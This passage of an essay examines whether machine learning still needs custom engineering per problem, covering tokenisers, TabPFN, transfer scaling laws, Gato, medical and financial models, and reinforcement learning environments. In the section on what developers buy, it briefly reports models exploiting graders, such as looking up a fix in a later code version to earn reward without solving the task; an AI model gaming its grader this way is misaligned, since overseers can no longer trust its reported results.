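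Brooks's case is weakest for language. A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words such as "ing", and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding (12,288 numbers in GPT-3). Brooks acknowledges that software finds the tokens automatically by counting which strings are common. He describes the embeddings as produced separately, before the main training, but in GPT models they are weights that gradient descent adjusts along with the rest. So people build little knowledge of language into either step by hand.

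Some models read bytes, the units in which computers store text, instead of tokens. Pagnoni and colleagues at Meta reported in December 2024 that their Byte Latent Transformer, with up to 8 billion weights, matched a token-based model trained with the same amount of computation. It used a small second model to decide how to group the bytes. In 2025 Hwang, Wang and Gu published H-Net, which learns the grouping along with the rest of the model and did better than a token-based transformer at equal computation.

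Brooks also describes the transformer itself as "a massive amount of human-generated architecture and engineering". He is right, but engineers did that work once. The same is true of tokens and frequency bands, since one tokeniser serves every problem that people can put into text. Brooks's examples therefore support the claim that each kind of signal needs its own hand-built engineering, and there are far fewer kinds of signal than learning problems. The claim still matters for signals that nobody knows how to record well, which is why he applies it to robots.

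### One algorithm, trained afresh each time

One algorithm can learn many tasks and still need a separate model for each. In 2015 Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind published DQN, a reinforcement learning program that played 49 games for the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s. It received the pixels on the screen and the score, and used the same network design and settings for every game. On 29 of the games it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score. But each game had its own set of weights, trained on about 38 days' worth of play. The Breakout network had no training on Pong, although both games consist of hitting a ball with a bat.

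DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018) learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and beat the strongest programs in each. The algorithm was the same for all three, but each game had its own training run, from nine hours for chess to 13 days for Go, on thousands of specialised chips. Engineers supplied each game's rules and worked out how to present its board and possible moves to the network.

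DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues released in 2023 and published in *Nature* in 2025, applied the idea to more than 150 tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and Minecraft. It learns to predict what will happen after each action and uses those predictions to practise. It was the first program to collect a diamond in Minecraft from scratch without human demonstrations. One configuration worked for all the tasks, which is the most important result for Brooks's claim. A reinforcement learning algorithm has many settings, such as how fast to learn and how much to explore, and researchers often spend weeks adjusting them for a new task. An algorithm that needs this adjustment is not really general. DreamerV3 needed little of it and still did better than methods specialised for particular kinds of task.

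This is strong evidence that different tasks don't need special-purpose learning code. It is much weaker evidence that many capabilities will arrive together, because each of the 150 tasks required its own body of experience, and someone had to build a simulator and a reward for each one.

### One trained network for many tables

TabPFN, a network for tables of data, also removes the separate training run. Suppose the telephone company wants to predict which customers will cancel, and has a table of 5,000 former and current customers with their monthly bill, length of contract, number of complaints and whether they cancelled. The standard tool for such problems has long been gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. An engineer trains the trees on this table and tunes their settings. With TabPFN, she gives the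 network the whole table and the new customers together, and it predicts in one pass which new customers will cancel, using in-context learning on rows instead of sentences.

Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, trained the network on about 100 million artificial tables. To make each table, their software draws a random diagram of causes and effects. It feeds random numbers into the starting points and passes them along the links, each of which transforms them, for example with a small neural network or a decision tree. It then picks some points as columns and one as the answer, and hides the answer in some rows. The network learns to fill in the hidden answers. Training took two weeks on eight consumer graphics cards, and nobody has to repeat it for a new table.

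The design is a transformer with a change for tables. Each cell exchanges information with the other cells in its row, and then with those in its column, so that the order of rows and columns makes no difference. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) gives the ideal prediction that such a network approximates as

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Here D is the labelled part of the table, x a new row, y its answer, and θ a process that might have generated the data. The ideal predictor averages over all such processes, weighting each by how well it fits D and how likely it was before D was seen. Solomonoff induction has the same form, but it starts from all programs, while TabPFN starts from the processes its designers chose to simulate. TabPFN therefore has a narrower bias but, unlike Solomonoff induction, can run on a computer.

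Hollmann and colleagues tested TabPFN on 57 real datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns. They rescaled the scores on each dataset so that the best method got 1 and the worst got 0. On the 29 datasets where the task was to predict a category, TabPFN averaged 0.939 in 2.8 seconds. CatBoost, a leading tree method, averaged 0.822 after up to four hours of tuning. AutoGluon, which tunes and combines many methods, averaged 0.914 with the same time limit. CatBoost did better on some datasets, and once trained it was much faster, taking 0.0002 seconds per prediction against 0.2 for TabPFN on a table of 10,000 rows. The researchers recommended other methods for larger tables.

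Those limits have since moved a long way, according to the company Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN.

| Version | Published | Maximum rows | Maximum columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-v1 | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 |
| TabPFN-v2 | January 2025 | 10,000 | 500 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | November 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3 | May 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| TabPFN-3.5 | September 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 |

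The original report, Prior Labs' *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), gave 50,000 rows for that version. The number of rows a network accepts is a poor guide to how well it uses them, and independent groups have not yet had time to test the newest version thoroughly. The best broad comparison, *Beyond IID* (Purucker, Tschalzev and colleagues, 2026), covers 142 datasets selected by hand from 1,128. It compared three pretrained networks of this type, including TabPFN-2.6, with eight conventional methods. The networks did as well or better on most kinds of data up to 100,000 rows. Conventional methods still led on larger tables and on "grouped" problems, where the new cases come from a source that is absent from the training data, such as another hospital. Some of the researchers work at Prior Labs, which makes the results that favor conventional methods more credible. Another study, *Established machine learning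 matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions*, found that conventional methods did as well as the pretrained networks on hospital records.

Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) narrows these gaps. By the company's own measurements, it ranks first overall on the same 142 datasets. Conventional neural networks still lead on large and grouped tables, and on tables where the task is to predict later events from earlier ones, but only when tuned and combined. That lead disappears below 100,000 rows. The general version also beats the company's specialised model for forecasting time series, without any extra training on time series.

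To get these scores, Prior Labs changed the artificial tables to include more grouped data, more columns, and more columns with very many categories, such as postcodes. It also dropped several hand-written transformations of the input and gave the network a richer encoding of each cell, including its rank within its column. So people still build in assumptions about tables, and much of that work is now designing training data. But they do it once per release, and the telephone company and the hospital both benefit.

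### Specialists and generalists on the same problem

Olympiad mathematics is the clearest case of a general system overtaking special ones. In July 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, worth 28 of 42 points. People first had to translate the problems into formal languages that the programs could work with, and one solution took three days. A year later, a version of Google's Gemini and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems and scored 35 points. Both were language models that read the problems in English and wrote ordinary proofs within the contestants' time limit. They did without the special structure of the earlier systems, but Gemini still had some special data, because Google had given it a collection of good solutions and general hints on olympiad problems.

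General and specialised designs are more closely matched at predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2, from 2020, has a good deal of biology and geometry built into it. It compares related proteins from many species, because parts that touch tend to change together during evolution, and it updates its estimates for three parts at a time, because the distances between three points constrain each other. In September 2025 Wang and colleagues at Apple published SimpleFold, which drops both features and uses ordinary transformer blocks, with 3 billion weights in the largest version. It came close to AlphaFold 2 on one standard test and was further behind on a harder one. So a network can predict protein structures with far less biology in its design, but SimpleFold is still the kind of specialist that Goldfeder and colleagues recommend, since it does nothing else. It also trained on roughly nine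 million structures, most of them predicted by earlier specialised systems, so it learned from those systems some of the knowledge that its design leaves out.

Chess shows the same dependence more clearly. In 2024 Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer to choose moves without searching ahead, and it reached grandmaster strength in fast online games against people. A plain design was sufficient, but the model needed training data from a specialized program. Stockfish, the leading chess engine, had evaluated the positions in the 10 million games it learned from.

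General language models have done much worse. In August 2025 Google's Kaggle platform held a chess tournament for eight of them. OpenAI's o3 won, and Carlsen, who commented on the final, rated it at about 1,200, which is weak for a club player. Some of its opponents lost games because they kept proposing illegal moves. Newer models are stronger, but Stockfish plays far better than even Carlsen. It examines millions of positions a second, and a language model that reasons in words cannot do anything similar. A model with access to a computer can run Stockfish, though, so the weakness often doesn't matter in practice. Stockfish has also become less hand-made. Since 2020 it has used a small neural network to judge positions, and its developers later deleted the rules that human experts had written to do this.

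### What remains of "coding" and "structure"

Special-purpose coding is the part of Brooks's sentence that has aged worst, at least as a statement about learning algorithms. Even improvements to these algorithms now spread between fields. Kingsbury and colleagues trained their speech recogniser with a variant of Muon, a form of gradient descent that developers had recently used for large language models. Its average error was 5.83%, against 5.99% with the older standard method. The phrase describes current practice better if it means code "for processing input data", as in Brooks's original version. Most speech systems still use frequency bands and most language models still use tokens, largely because this takes less computation. But that code is specific to a kind of signal, and a developer with a new problem in text or speech can usually reuse it.

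The "custom learning structure for each new problem domain" is now mainly a way to get the best result. The same speech recogniser contains several design choices made for speech. When the researchers replaced or removed them one at a time, the average error rose from 5.83% to between 5.92% and 6.00%. A product team would want that improvement, but the recogniser would still be useful without it. In chess, however, specialised search makes the difference between a weak club player and the strongest player in the world. Tuned conventional methods still have an advantage for large tables and for new hospitals, but it is shrinking.

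Brooks's claim about structure is most fairly read as saying that a system without its own preparation is not good enough to use. Read that way, it was mostly right in 2017 but is now mostly wrong for text, images, speech and medium-sized tables. His 2019 charge of sleight of hand has held up better. SimpleFold and the chess transformer learned from answers produced by specialist programs, and TabPFN's designers put what they know about tables into the millions of artificial ones they generate to train it. A forecaster who counts only network designs will therefore overestimate how much of the preparation has disappeared.

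## Does training on one kind of data help with another?

If most of the preparation for a new problem now goes into data, the amount of data a problem still needs depends on transfer, which is how much training on one kind of data helps with another. The telephone company could measure transfer with two models of the same size. It would train one from scratch on 2,000 labelled complaints. It would train the other to predict words in ordinary text, then train it on the same 2,000 complaints. If the first model sorted 80% of new letters correctly and the second 90%, the earlier training would have raised accuracy by ten percentage points.

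Percentage points are hard to compare between tasks, so researchers also measure how much data pretraining saves. Suppose the model needs 2,000 labelled letters to reach 90% with pretraining and 30,000 without it. Pretraining then saves 28,000 labels, or $56,000 at an invented price of $2 a label. This saving directly measures how far transfer lowers c, the extra cost of each new task.

### Early results from images

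The first layer of an image network almost always learns to detect edges at various angles and blobs of colour, which are useful for any photograph. The last layer is specific to its task, with one output for each category, such as "Siamese cat". Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, measured where the layers change from general to specific. They split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 pictures each, and trained an eight-layer network on each half. They then copied the first few layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers above them on B. Copying the first two layers worked almost as well on B as using B's own. Copying three was slightly worse, and copying four or more reduced performance further.

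Some of that loss arose because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and were then separated. Freezing B's own middle layers and retraining the layers above them on B also lowered accuracy, although the categories had not changed. Retraining did not restore the fit between the layers. Specialisation was the main problem only in layers 6 and 7. When the copied layers were free to keep learning, the loss disappeared, and the network beat one trained only on B by 1.6% on average, although B had plenty of pictures of its own. Transfer was weaker when A contained man-made objects and B natural ones.

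By 2019, starting medical image networks from weights trained on ImageNet was standard practice. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this helped with photographs of the retina, which doctors use to find eye disease in people with diabetes. Each percentage below is the chance that a network scores a random eye that needs a specialist higher than a random eye that doesn't.

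| Network | Retinal images for training | From scratch | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | About 200,000 | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| CBR-LargeT, about a third of the size | About 200,000 | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 5,000 | 92.2% | 94.6% |
| CBR-LargeT | 5,000 | 93.6% | 93.9% |

Pretraining on a million everyday photographs gave almost no benefit when there were plenty of retinal images to train on. When there were only 5,000, it helped the large network, which has too many weights for so little data, but barely helped the smaller one. Results on chest x-rays were mixed. Raghu and colleagues also found that copying only the typical size of the pretrained weights, without the features they encode, made training much faster. So part of the benefit of pretraining is a better starting point for gradient descent, which doesn't depend on anything the network learned about pictures.

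### A formula for the data saved

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured transfer over a much wider range. At OpenAI, they trained transformers of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models saw only Python, while others first trained on 24 billion characters of ordinary text. When Python was scarce, the data saved followed a simple formula:

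D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β.

D_F is the amount of Python the pretrained model trains on, in characters, and N is the number of weights. D_T is the extra Python that a model of the same size would need to do equally well without pretraining. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

Take a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python. 300,000^0.18 is about 9.7 and 40,000,000^0.38 is about 774, so

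D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters.

Pretraining therefore had the same effect as having almost 500 times as much Python. (Hernandez and colleagues read this case off their graph as roughly 1,000 times, so the formula can be wrong by a factor of two.) But it took 24 billion characters of text to replace 142 million characters of Python, or about 170 to one. That is worthwhile only because text is so much easier to get than most specialised data.

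Pretraining helps most when target data are scarce. With ten times as much Python, D_T rises by only half, so the multiplier falls from about 475 to about 72. This is likely because text and code share features, such as English words in comments and names that reappear later. Pretraining teaches the model these features, so it can use a small amount of Python to learn what is specific to code. With much more Python, the model would learn the shared features even without pretraining.

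Larger models also benefit more from pretraining, which saves 2.4 times as much data when a model has ten times as many weights. When Python data was scarce, models without pretraining soon stopped improving as they got larger, while pretrained models kept improving.

Web text contains some Python, so the models might have learned it there. To check, the researchers added Python equal to 0.3% of the text, about as much as it would take to match the ability the larger models had gained from text alone. If that ability had come entirely from hidden Python, the addition should have doubled the effective data. It multiplied the effective data by 4.5, so there can't have been much hidden Python, and most of the benefit came from the text itself.

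Pretraining can also hurt. Given more than 100 million characters of Python, models with a million weights did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained. Small pretrained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data at which models of their size normally stop improving. Hernandez and colleagues call this "ossification", because the weights seem to become fixed in a form that suits the first kind of data. They did little tuning and say that large models may behave differently. The harm also appeared where target data were abundant, and most people who rely on pretraining do so because they have little target data.

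Pretraining on data closer to the target helps more, though the gain was smaller than the researchers expected. When half the pretraining data consisted of code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096. In the same example, D_T is about 545 million characters, almost four times the earlier figure. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that training on Python is much better than training on other programming languages, and recommended training entirely on the target data where possible. Their conclusion supports Brooks, at least about the best results.

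The original formula is based on one target, Python, but later work on other kinds of data found similar results. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) applied the same law to recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Pretraining reduced the data needed for all six tasks, and did so most for the task closest to the pretraining. *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging* (2026) measured how much each kind of scan helps with each of the others, and used the results to choose a training mix. At one medium-sized budget, that mix had an average error of 0.0451, compared with 0.0712 for a mix in proportion to the available data. The biggest improvement was on a type of PET scan, and the new mix gave more of the budget to scans that gained little from the others. So even within medical imaging, some problems depend mainly on their own data. Theorists are still working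 out when pretraining should help at all. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh and Wu, 2026) studies the question for a simple linear method.

### One network for 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato was a harder test because its tasks had so little in common. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one transformer with 1.2 billion weights on text, captioned pictures and 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, controlling simulated robots and stacking blocks with a real robot arm. Gato used the same weights for everything, whereas DQN had needed separate weights for each game. Gato reached at least half of an expert program's score on more than 450 of the tasks.

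This doesn't show that the tasks helped each other, since a large network could store hundreds of unrelated skills. To test for transfer, Reed and colleagues kept four tasks out of pretraining, then trained several versions of a smaller Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. They compared these with a network that had no pretraining.

| New task | Pretrained on text and images only | Pretrained on similar tasks only | Pretrained on everything |
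|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | No benefit | Helped | Helped most |
| Assembly with a simulated robot arm | Harmed | Helped | Helped slightly more |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Helped | Helped, almost to the maximum score | No further benefit |
| Boxing on the Atari | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining | Worse than no pretraining |

The assembly task is a clear case of negative transfer. It involved no images, so captions and web pages could do little to help. Captions did help with the 3D world, which looked enough like real photographs. Reed and colleagues suspect that Boxing gained nothing because its screen looks unlike the rest of the data, but this explanation isn't entirely convincing, since the "similar tasks" were other Atari games.

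Sharing one network also hurt performance on Atari games. A network of the same size trained only on 51 of these games beat the average human on 44, against 23 for Gato. The researchers expected a larger Gato to do better, but had kept it small enough to control a robot in real time. Earlier training helped a lot when the new task was close to an old one. Gato, which had already learned to stack red blocks on blue ones, was given 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, plus some simulated ones. It then succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 0.5% for a network trained from scratch. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) concluded that Gato did not yet fully benefit from combining its tasks, which seems fair. But Gato is tiny by present standards, so its failures are weak evidence of what larger models can do.

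### Specialist models against general ones

If a field needs its own data, a model trained on that data should beat a general model. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained a model with 50 billion weights on 363 billion tokens of financial documents and 345 billion tokens of general text. Citing earlier specialist models, Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) argued in *BloombergGPT* that general models could not replace specialist ones. They reported large gains over existing models on financial tasks. According to *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025), Bloomberg's model was the best of its size overall but did worse than PaLM, which was about ten times larger.

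BloombergGPT's lead in finance was short-lived. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT. Later that year, Li, Chan and colleagues found that GPT-4 correctly answered 76% of a set of questions about company reports, compared with 43% for BloombergGPT.

In medicine, too, a general model beat a specialised one. In 2023 Nori and colleagues at Microsoft got 90.2% on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam from GPT-4, which had no special medical training. Med-PaLM 2, Google's medical model, had scored 86.5%. But for each question, the Microsoft team's software added similar solved questions to the prompt and took a vote over several answers, so some of the special data and structure came from the prompting instead of the training.

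General models have mostly kept this lead. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, well above every specialised medical model. The leading general models also beat the medical ones in *PsychiatryBench* (2025). *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026) used photographs of wounds that the models had not seen. ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1%, both ahead of the specialised models.

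But the general models in these comparisons are far larger than the medical ones and were almost certainly trained on a lot of medical text. Their success doesn't prove that training on novels and computer code helped them diagnose patients. Comparing a medical model with the general model it came from is a better test, because the two have the same size and pretraining.

The results of that test are mixed. *Medmarks* (2026) compared six medical models with their general counterparts and found gains on most datasets. But neither version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, beat plain Gemma 3 on the wound dataset. In *CareMedEval dataset* (2025), which tests critical reading of medical papers, only one pair of models differed significantly. In *MedLoCoMo* (2026), which uses questions about patients with several hospital stays, medical training did not consistently put models ahead of the strongest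 general ones. Extra medical training helps with some tasks, but a much larger general model usually gains more from its size and breadth.

Specialist data can still make a small model competitive. MedGemma, with 27 billion weights, scored 5.9% in *LiveMedBench*, close to the 6.4% of Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. That could matter to a hospital that wants to run a model on its own computers, although both scores are too low for patients to rely on. Medical training would probably improve the best general models too, according to *Medmarks*. Good evidence from everyday practice is lacking, according to *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* (2025), so exam results may not show which kind of model a clinic should choose.

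Finance and medicine still need financial and medical text, but developers of general models now collect much of it as part of F, the shared cost. This is the important change for Brooks's claim, because a hospital doesn't have to collect the text again as long as people have written about its problem.

### Rare things remain hard

Many problems are not like that. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examined 34 models that connect pictures with text. Some, such as OpenAI's CLIP, choose the best label for a picture, and others draw a picture from a description. Developers call such models "zero-shot" when they handle a category without special training for it. The paper counted how often 4,029 concepts, from "goldfish" to "brushing teeth", appeared in the pretraining data, and compared those counts with how well the models handled each concept.

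Performance rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. If, for illustration, ten times as many examples added ten points, going from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 times as many. The pattern held after the researchers removed the 50 million training examples, out of 200 million, that were most similar to the test pictures. It also held for models trained entirely on artificial images. More than two-thirds of the concepts hardly appeared in the data. On a test built from 290 of the rarest, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, accuracy was up to 20 points lower than on ImageNet.

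This is strong evidence against the idea that broad training makes a model equally good at everything. Part of the problem is unavoidable, because a model can't work out which bird people call a tropical kingbird from knowledge of other birds. It has to be told. Rare species may also be harder to tell apart than common objects. The study is therefore better evidence about knowledge of particular things than about skills such as reasoning, where more carries over. Larger models also appeared to be closing the gap between rare and common concepts, although the vibrations of the factory's bearings are probably even rarer in public data than wormsnakes.

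### Why test scores rise together

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, which looks like transfer on a large scale. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 language models on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other abilities. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum that accounts for the most of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three explained about 97%. A formula fitted only to weaker models could predict how well GPT-4 would carry out tasks as an agent.

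In 2025, the research institute Epoch AI published a similar analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, using newer models and a wider range of tests. The first component explained only about half the variation in scores. Models scored high on the second, much weaker component if they were good at working as agents but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised this as a description of Claude, Anthropic's series of models.

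This resembles the *g* factor in psychology, the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities, while people who predict AGI often mean the number of abilities. A system could have many abilities without any of them helping with the others.

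Suppose law and chemistry have nothing in common, and a developer buys separate training data for each subject every year. Its next three models score 20, 40 and 60 in law, and 30, 50 and 70 in chemistry. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated and a single component explains all the variation, although nothing the models learned about law improved their chemistry. More computing power could also make both scores rise together, by helping a model learn more from each part of its data.

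The correlation between test scores also depends on the range of models compared. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between tests, and 0.68 between tests of different kinds, such as mathematics and coding. But it warns that correlations will be higher between tests that cover models from many years, because a 2025 model outscores a 2019 model on almost any test. These correlations help predict a new model's scores as long as developers keep training for everything, but they are much less useful for predicting what would happen if developers stopped collecting data for one field.

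Epoch AI describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, raising one underlying ability improves everything. In the "contingent" world, every ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers can afford to provide them. Claude is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and Claude did not also become exceptional at mathematics. Developers' spending on reinforcement learning environments for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though they might buy these even if the training transferred well.

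Outsiders can't easily tell whether training on one kind of data helps with another because, as Cotra noted, they don't know what the models trained on. Developers could test this by training the same model with and without one kind of data and comparing its other abilities.

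## Do language models still have to be trained skill by skill?

Developers buy reinforcement learning environments for particular industries. These are simulated settings with tasks and an automatic grader, and they are probably the closest thing today to the custom preparation Brooks described. If every skill needs its own environment, the companies that train general models are still doing that preparation, though their customers don't see it. But if a few thousand environments can teach a model to cope with almost any task, most of the preparation will eventually be finished.

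### How an environment trains a model

Suppose a developer wants its model to work with the telephone company's billing software. Engineers build a copy of the software and fill it with invented customers. The *task* is an instruction, such as "refund customer 4417's duplicate charge for March". In its *attempt*, the model looks up the customer, opens the March bill and issues a refund. A *grader*, here a short program, checks that the right amount went to the right account and that nothing else changed, and gives a *reward* of 1 if so and 0 if not. The *update* adjusts the model's weights to make the steps in successful attempts more likely.

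In GRPO, a common method for language models, the model attempts each task several times, and the update compares each reward R_i with the others in its group:

A_i = (R_i − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R).

If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an A of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The update makes every step of the two successful attempts more likely, including any pointless ones, because the grader scored only the result. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the task.

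Tasks therefore have to match the model's current ability. Several practitioners want a model to succeed at least 2% to 3% of the time when it starts on a task, and one would discard a task once the model succeeds about 70% of the time. An environment therefore needs harder tasks as the model improves.

### What developers buy

These practitioners were among 18 people at environment startups and AI companies whom Barber and Denain surveyed for Epoch AI in January 2026. The first environments were for mathematics and programming, because a program can easily check the answers. Demand is now growing for environments that cover office work, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records. Startups build copies of Airbnb, Excel and the Bloomberg terminal, a data service for traders. One copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, whereas a programming environment often supports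 only one task.

A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000, and occasionally $20,000 for complex software engineering. The research firm SemiAnalysis put the price of a simple copy of a website at about $20,000, but one interviewee mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of a product like Slack. Sellers charge four to five times as much for exclusive access. In September 2025 the technology publication The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments within a year. At the usual prices, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks. That is still small compared with spending on computing power, since OpenAI alone was expected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

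A good copy of the billing software, with 300 tasks at $1,000 each, might cost $600,000, twelve times the invented price of the 2017 complaint sorter. But the model's developer pays once, and every company that uses the same software benefits. The expense has moved from c, the cost of each new task, to F, the shared cost. If skills don't carry over, however, F grows with every program and procedure the developer wants to cover.

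The interviewees worried most about models that exploit the grader. A model asked to repair a program can sometimes look up the repair in a later version of the code. It then earns the full reward without learning to repair anything. Finding such loopholes takes many rounds of testing. A model can therefore learn less from a large set of environments than their price suggests. One lab researcher complained of a "large amount of useless bad environments", many of them buggy copies of websites.

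### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, thinks this spending is hard to reconcile with a belief that general AI is near. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he notes that people don't need to practice with every piece of software they might use before they start work. He argues that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, there is no point in building in skills beforehand, and if they won't, general AI is not imminent.

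Patel's best example comes from a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work is looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. The researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thinks this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently and nobody will build a training pipeline for every small part of every job. Human workers are valuable because they learn such things without one. So c has to be close to zero for the hundreds of minor tasks that make up a job, since none of them is worth a project of its own.

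One objection is that companies only need models that can automate AI research, because those models can then work out how to learn on the job. Patel finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so companies that teach this must expect their models to go on learning poorly.

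That inference is weak, because a company that expects human-like learners in three years still wants to sell a spreadsheet agent this year. Calling the environments pointless also goes too far. Even an excellent learner would save time if it already knew how to use a browser, and a company can teach that skill once and copy it to every user. Patel accepts this for common tools, but replies that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge of a particular company. For example, a model might know the billing software perfectly and still not know which complaints the telephone company's manager wants to see herself. This part of his argument is much stronger, especially as he defines general AI as the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

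Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, had told Patel in an interview the month before that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared today's models to a student who becomes one of the best competitive programmers after 10,000 hours of practice. Another student, who practises for only 100 hours and also does well, will probably have the better career. The comparison describes the problem well but does not show whether more varied practice would fix it.

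### The bet on variety

Many AI developers are betting that training on "millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of diverse RL environments" would more or less produce general AI, as Patel describes their view in a 2026 essay, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The precedent is pretraining. Researchers once built separate systems for translating, summarising and answering questions, until models trained to predict varied text learned to do all three.

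Variety plausibly matters because it makes memorising less useful. A model that practises in one simulated shop can do well by memorising where the buttons are. In a thousand programs with different buttons, it is simpler to learn habits that work everywhere, such as making a plan, checking the result of each step and trying something else after an error. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described a similar effect at the end of 2025, writing that models trained on many checkable tasks spontaneously develop strategies that look like reasoning. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) makes the same case for changing the rules and interfaces a model meets, and argues that no amount of experience in one fixed world can substitute for this variation.

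Defenders of the bet can also accept Sutskever's complaint. Patel grants them the argument that models might learn a million times less efficiently than people during training, but a company pays for training once and spreads the cost over billions of conversations. Only how quickly the model learns within a conversation matters to the user, and this has been improving. If a new employee takes six months to become useful, perhaps a future model could read six months of the company's records instead.

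In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research doubts the claim that reinforcement learning environments have so far been poor and that good ones will cause a sudden jump in progress. Better environments, he argues, were probably already responsible for much of the progress in 2024 and 2025. A steady trend is made up of many such improvements, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it.

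He still expects a lot of spending. A billion dollars would buy 10 million environments at $100 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each, and companies can use them in several training runs. He thinks it reasonable to spend about as much on an environment as on the computing power to train with it, and he put the computing at $10 to $1,000 for a hard programming task. A reader objected that this was ten or a hundred times too low. Barber and Denain cite an estimate of about $2,400 in computing per task from Mechanize, a company that makes environments. If that is right, a badly made $200 task wastes far more money on computing than its low price saves.

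Greenblatt's argument is consistent with both sides of the dispute about transfer. Models could keep improving at the same rate because they acquire general skills, or because companies buy more environments every year.

### Training on mathematics alone

Controlled experiments are better evidence, because researchers know what the model practised. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base, an open 14-billion-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on about 47,000 mathematics problems in two ways. In supervised tuning, the model learned to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers. The table gives average scores on four tests of each kind.

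| Kind of test | Before training | Supervised tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Science, programming, planning, medicine | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, instructions, everyday facts | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0, but its four individual scores average 51.0.) Both methods improved mathematics scores, but supervised tuning more than halved the average score for conversation, instructions and everyday facts. Reinforcement learning improved scores in all three groups.

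The reason seems to be that reinforcement learning changes the model less. It strengthens things the model already sometimes does, whereas supervised tuning makes it imitate another model's wording. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, the reinforcement-trained model's choice of words departed from the original model's ranking in 14 places, and the supervised model's in 158. Many of the 158 were words like "Wait" and "Hmm", which belong in a worked solution to a mathematics problem.

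Much of the apparent transfer comes from one test of planning, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7 to 65.4 with reinforcement learning and higher still with supervised tuning. The original model had not been through any post-training, so it may have known many of the answers but failed to give them in the required form. Without ACPBench, the average gain in that row falls from about 21 points to 9.5 across the other three tests. That is still a real benefit from training on mathematics alone, though well below the 26 points that the model gained in mathematics.

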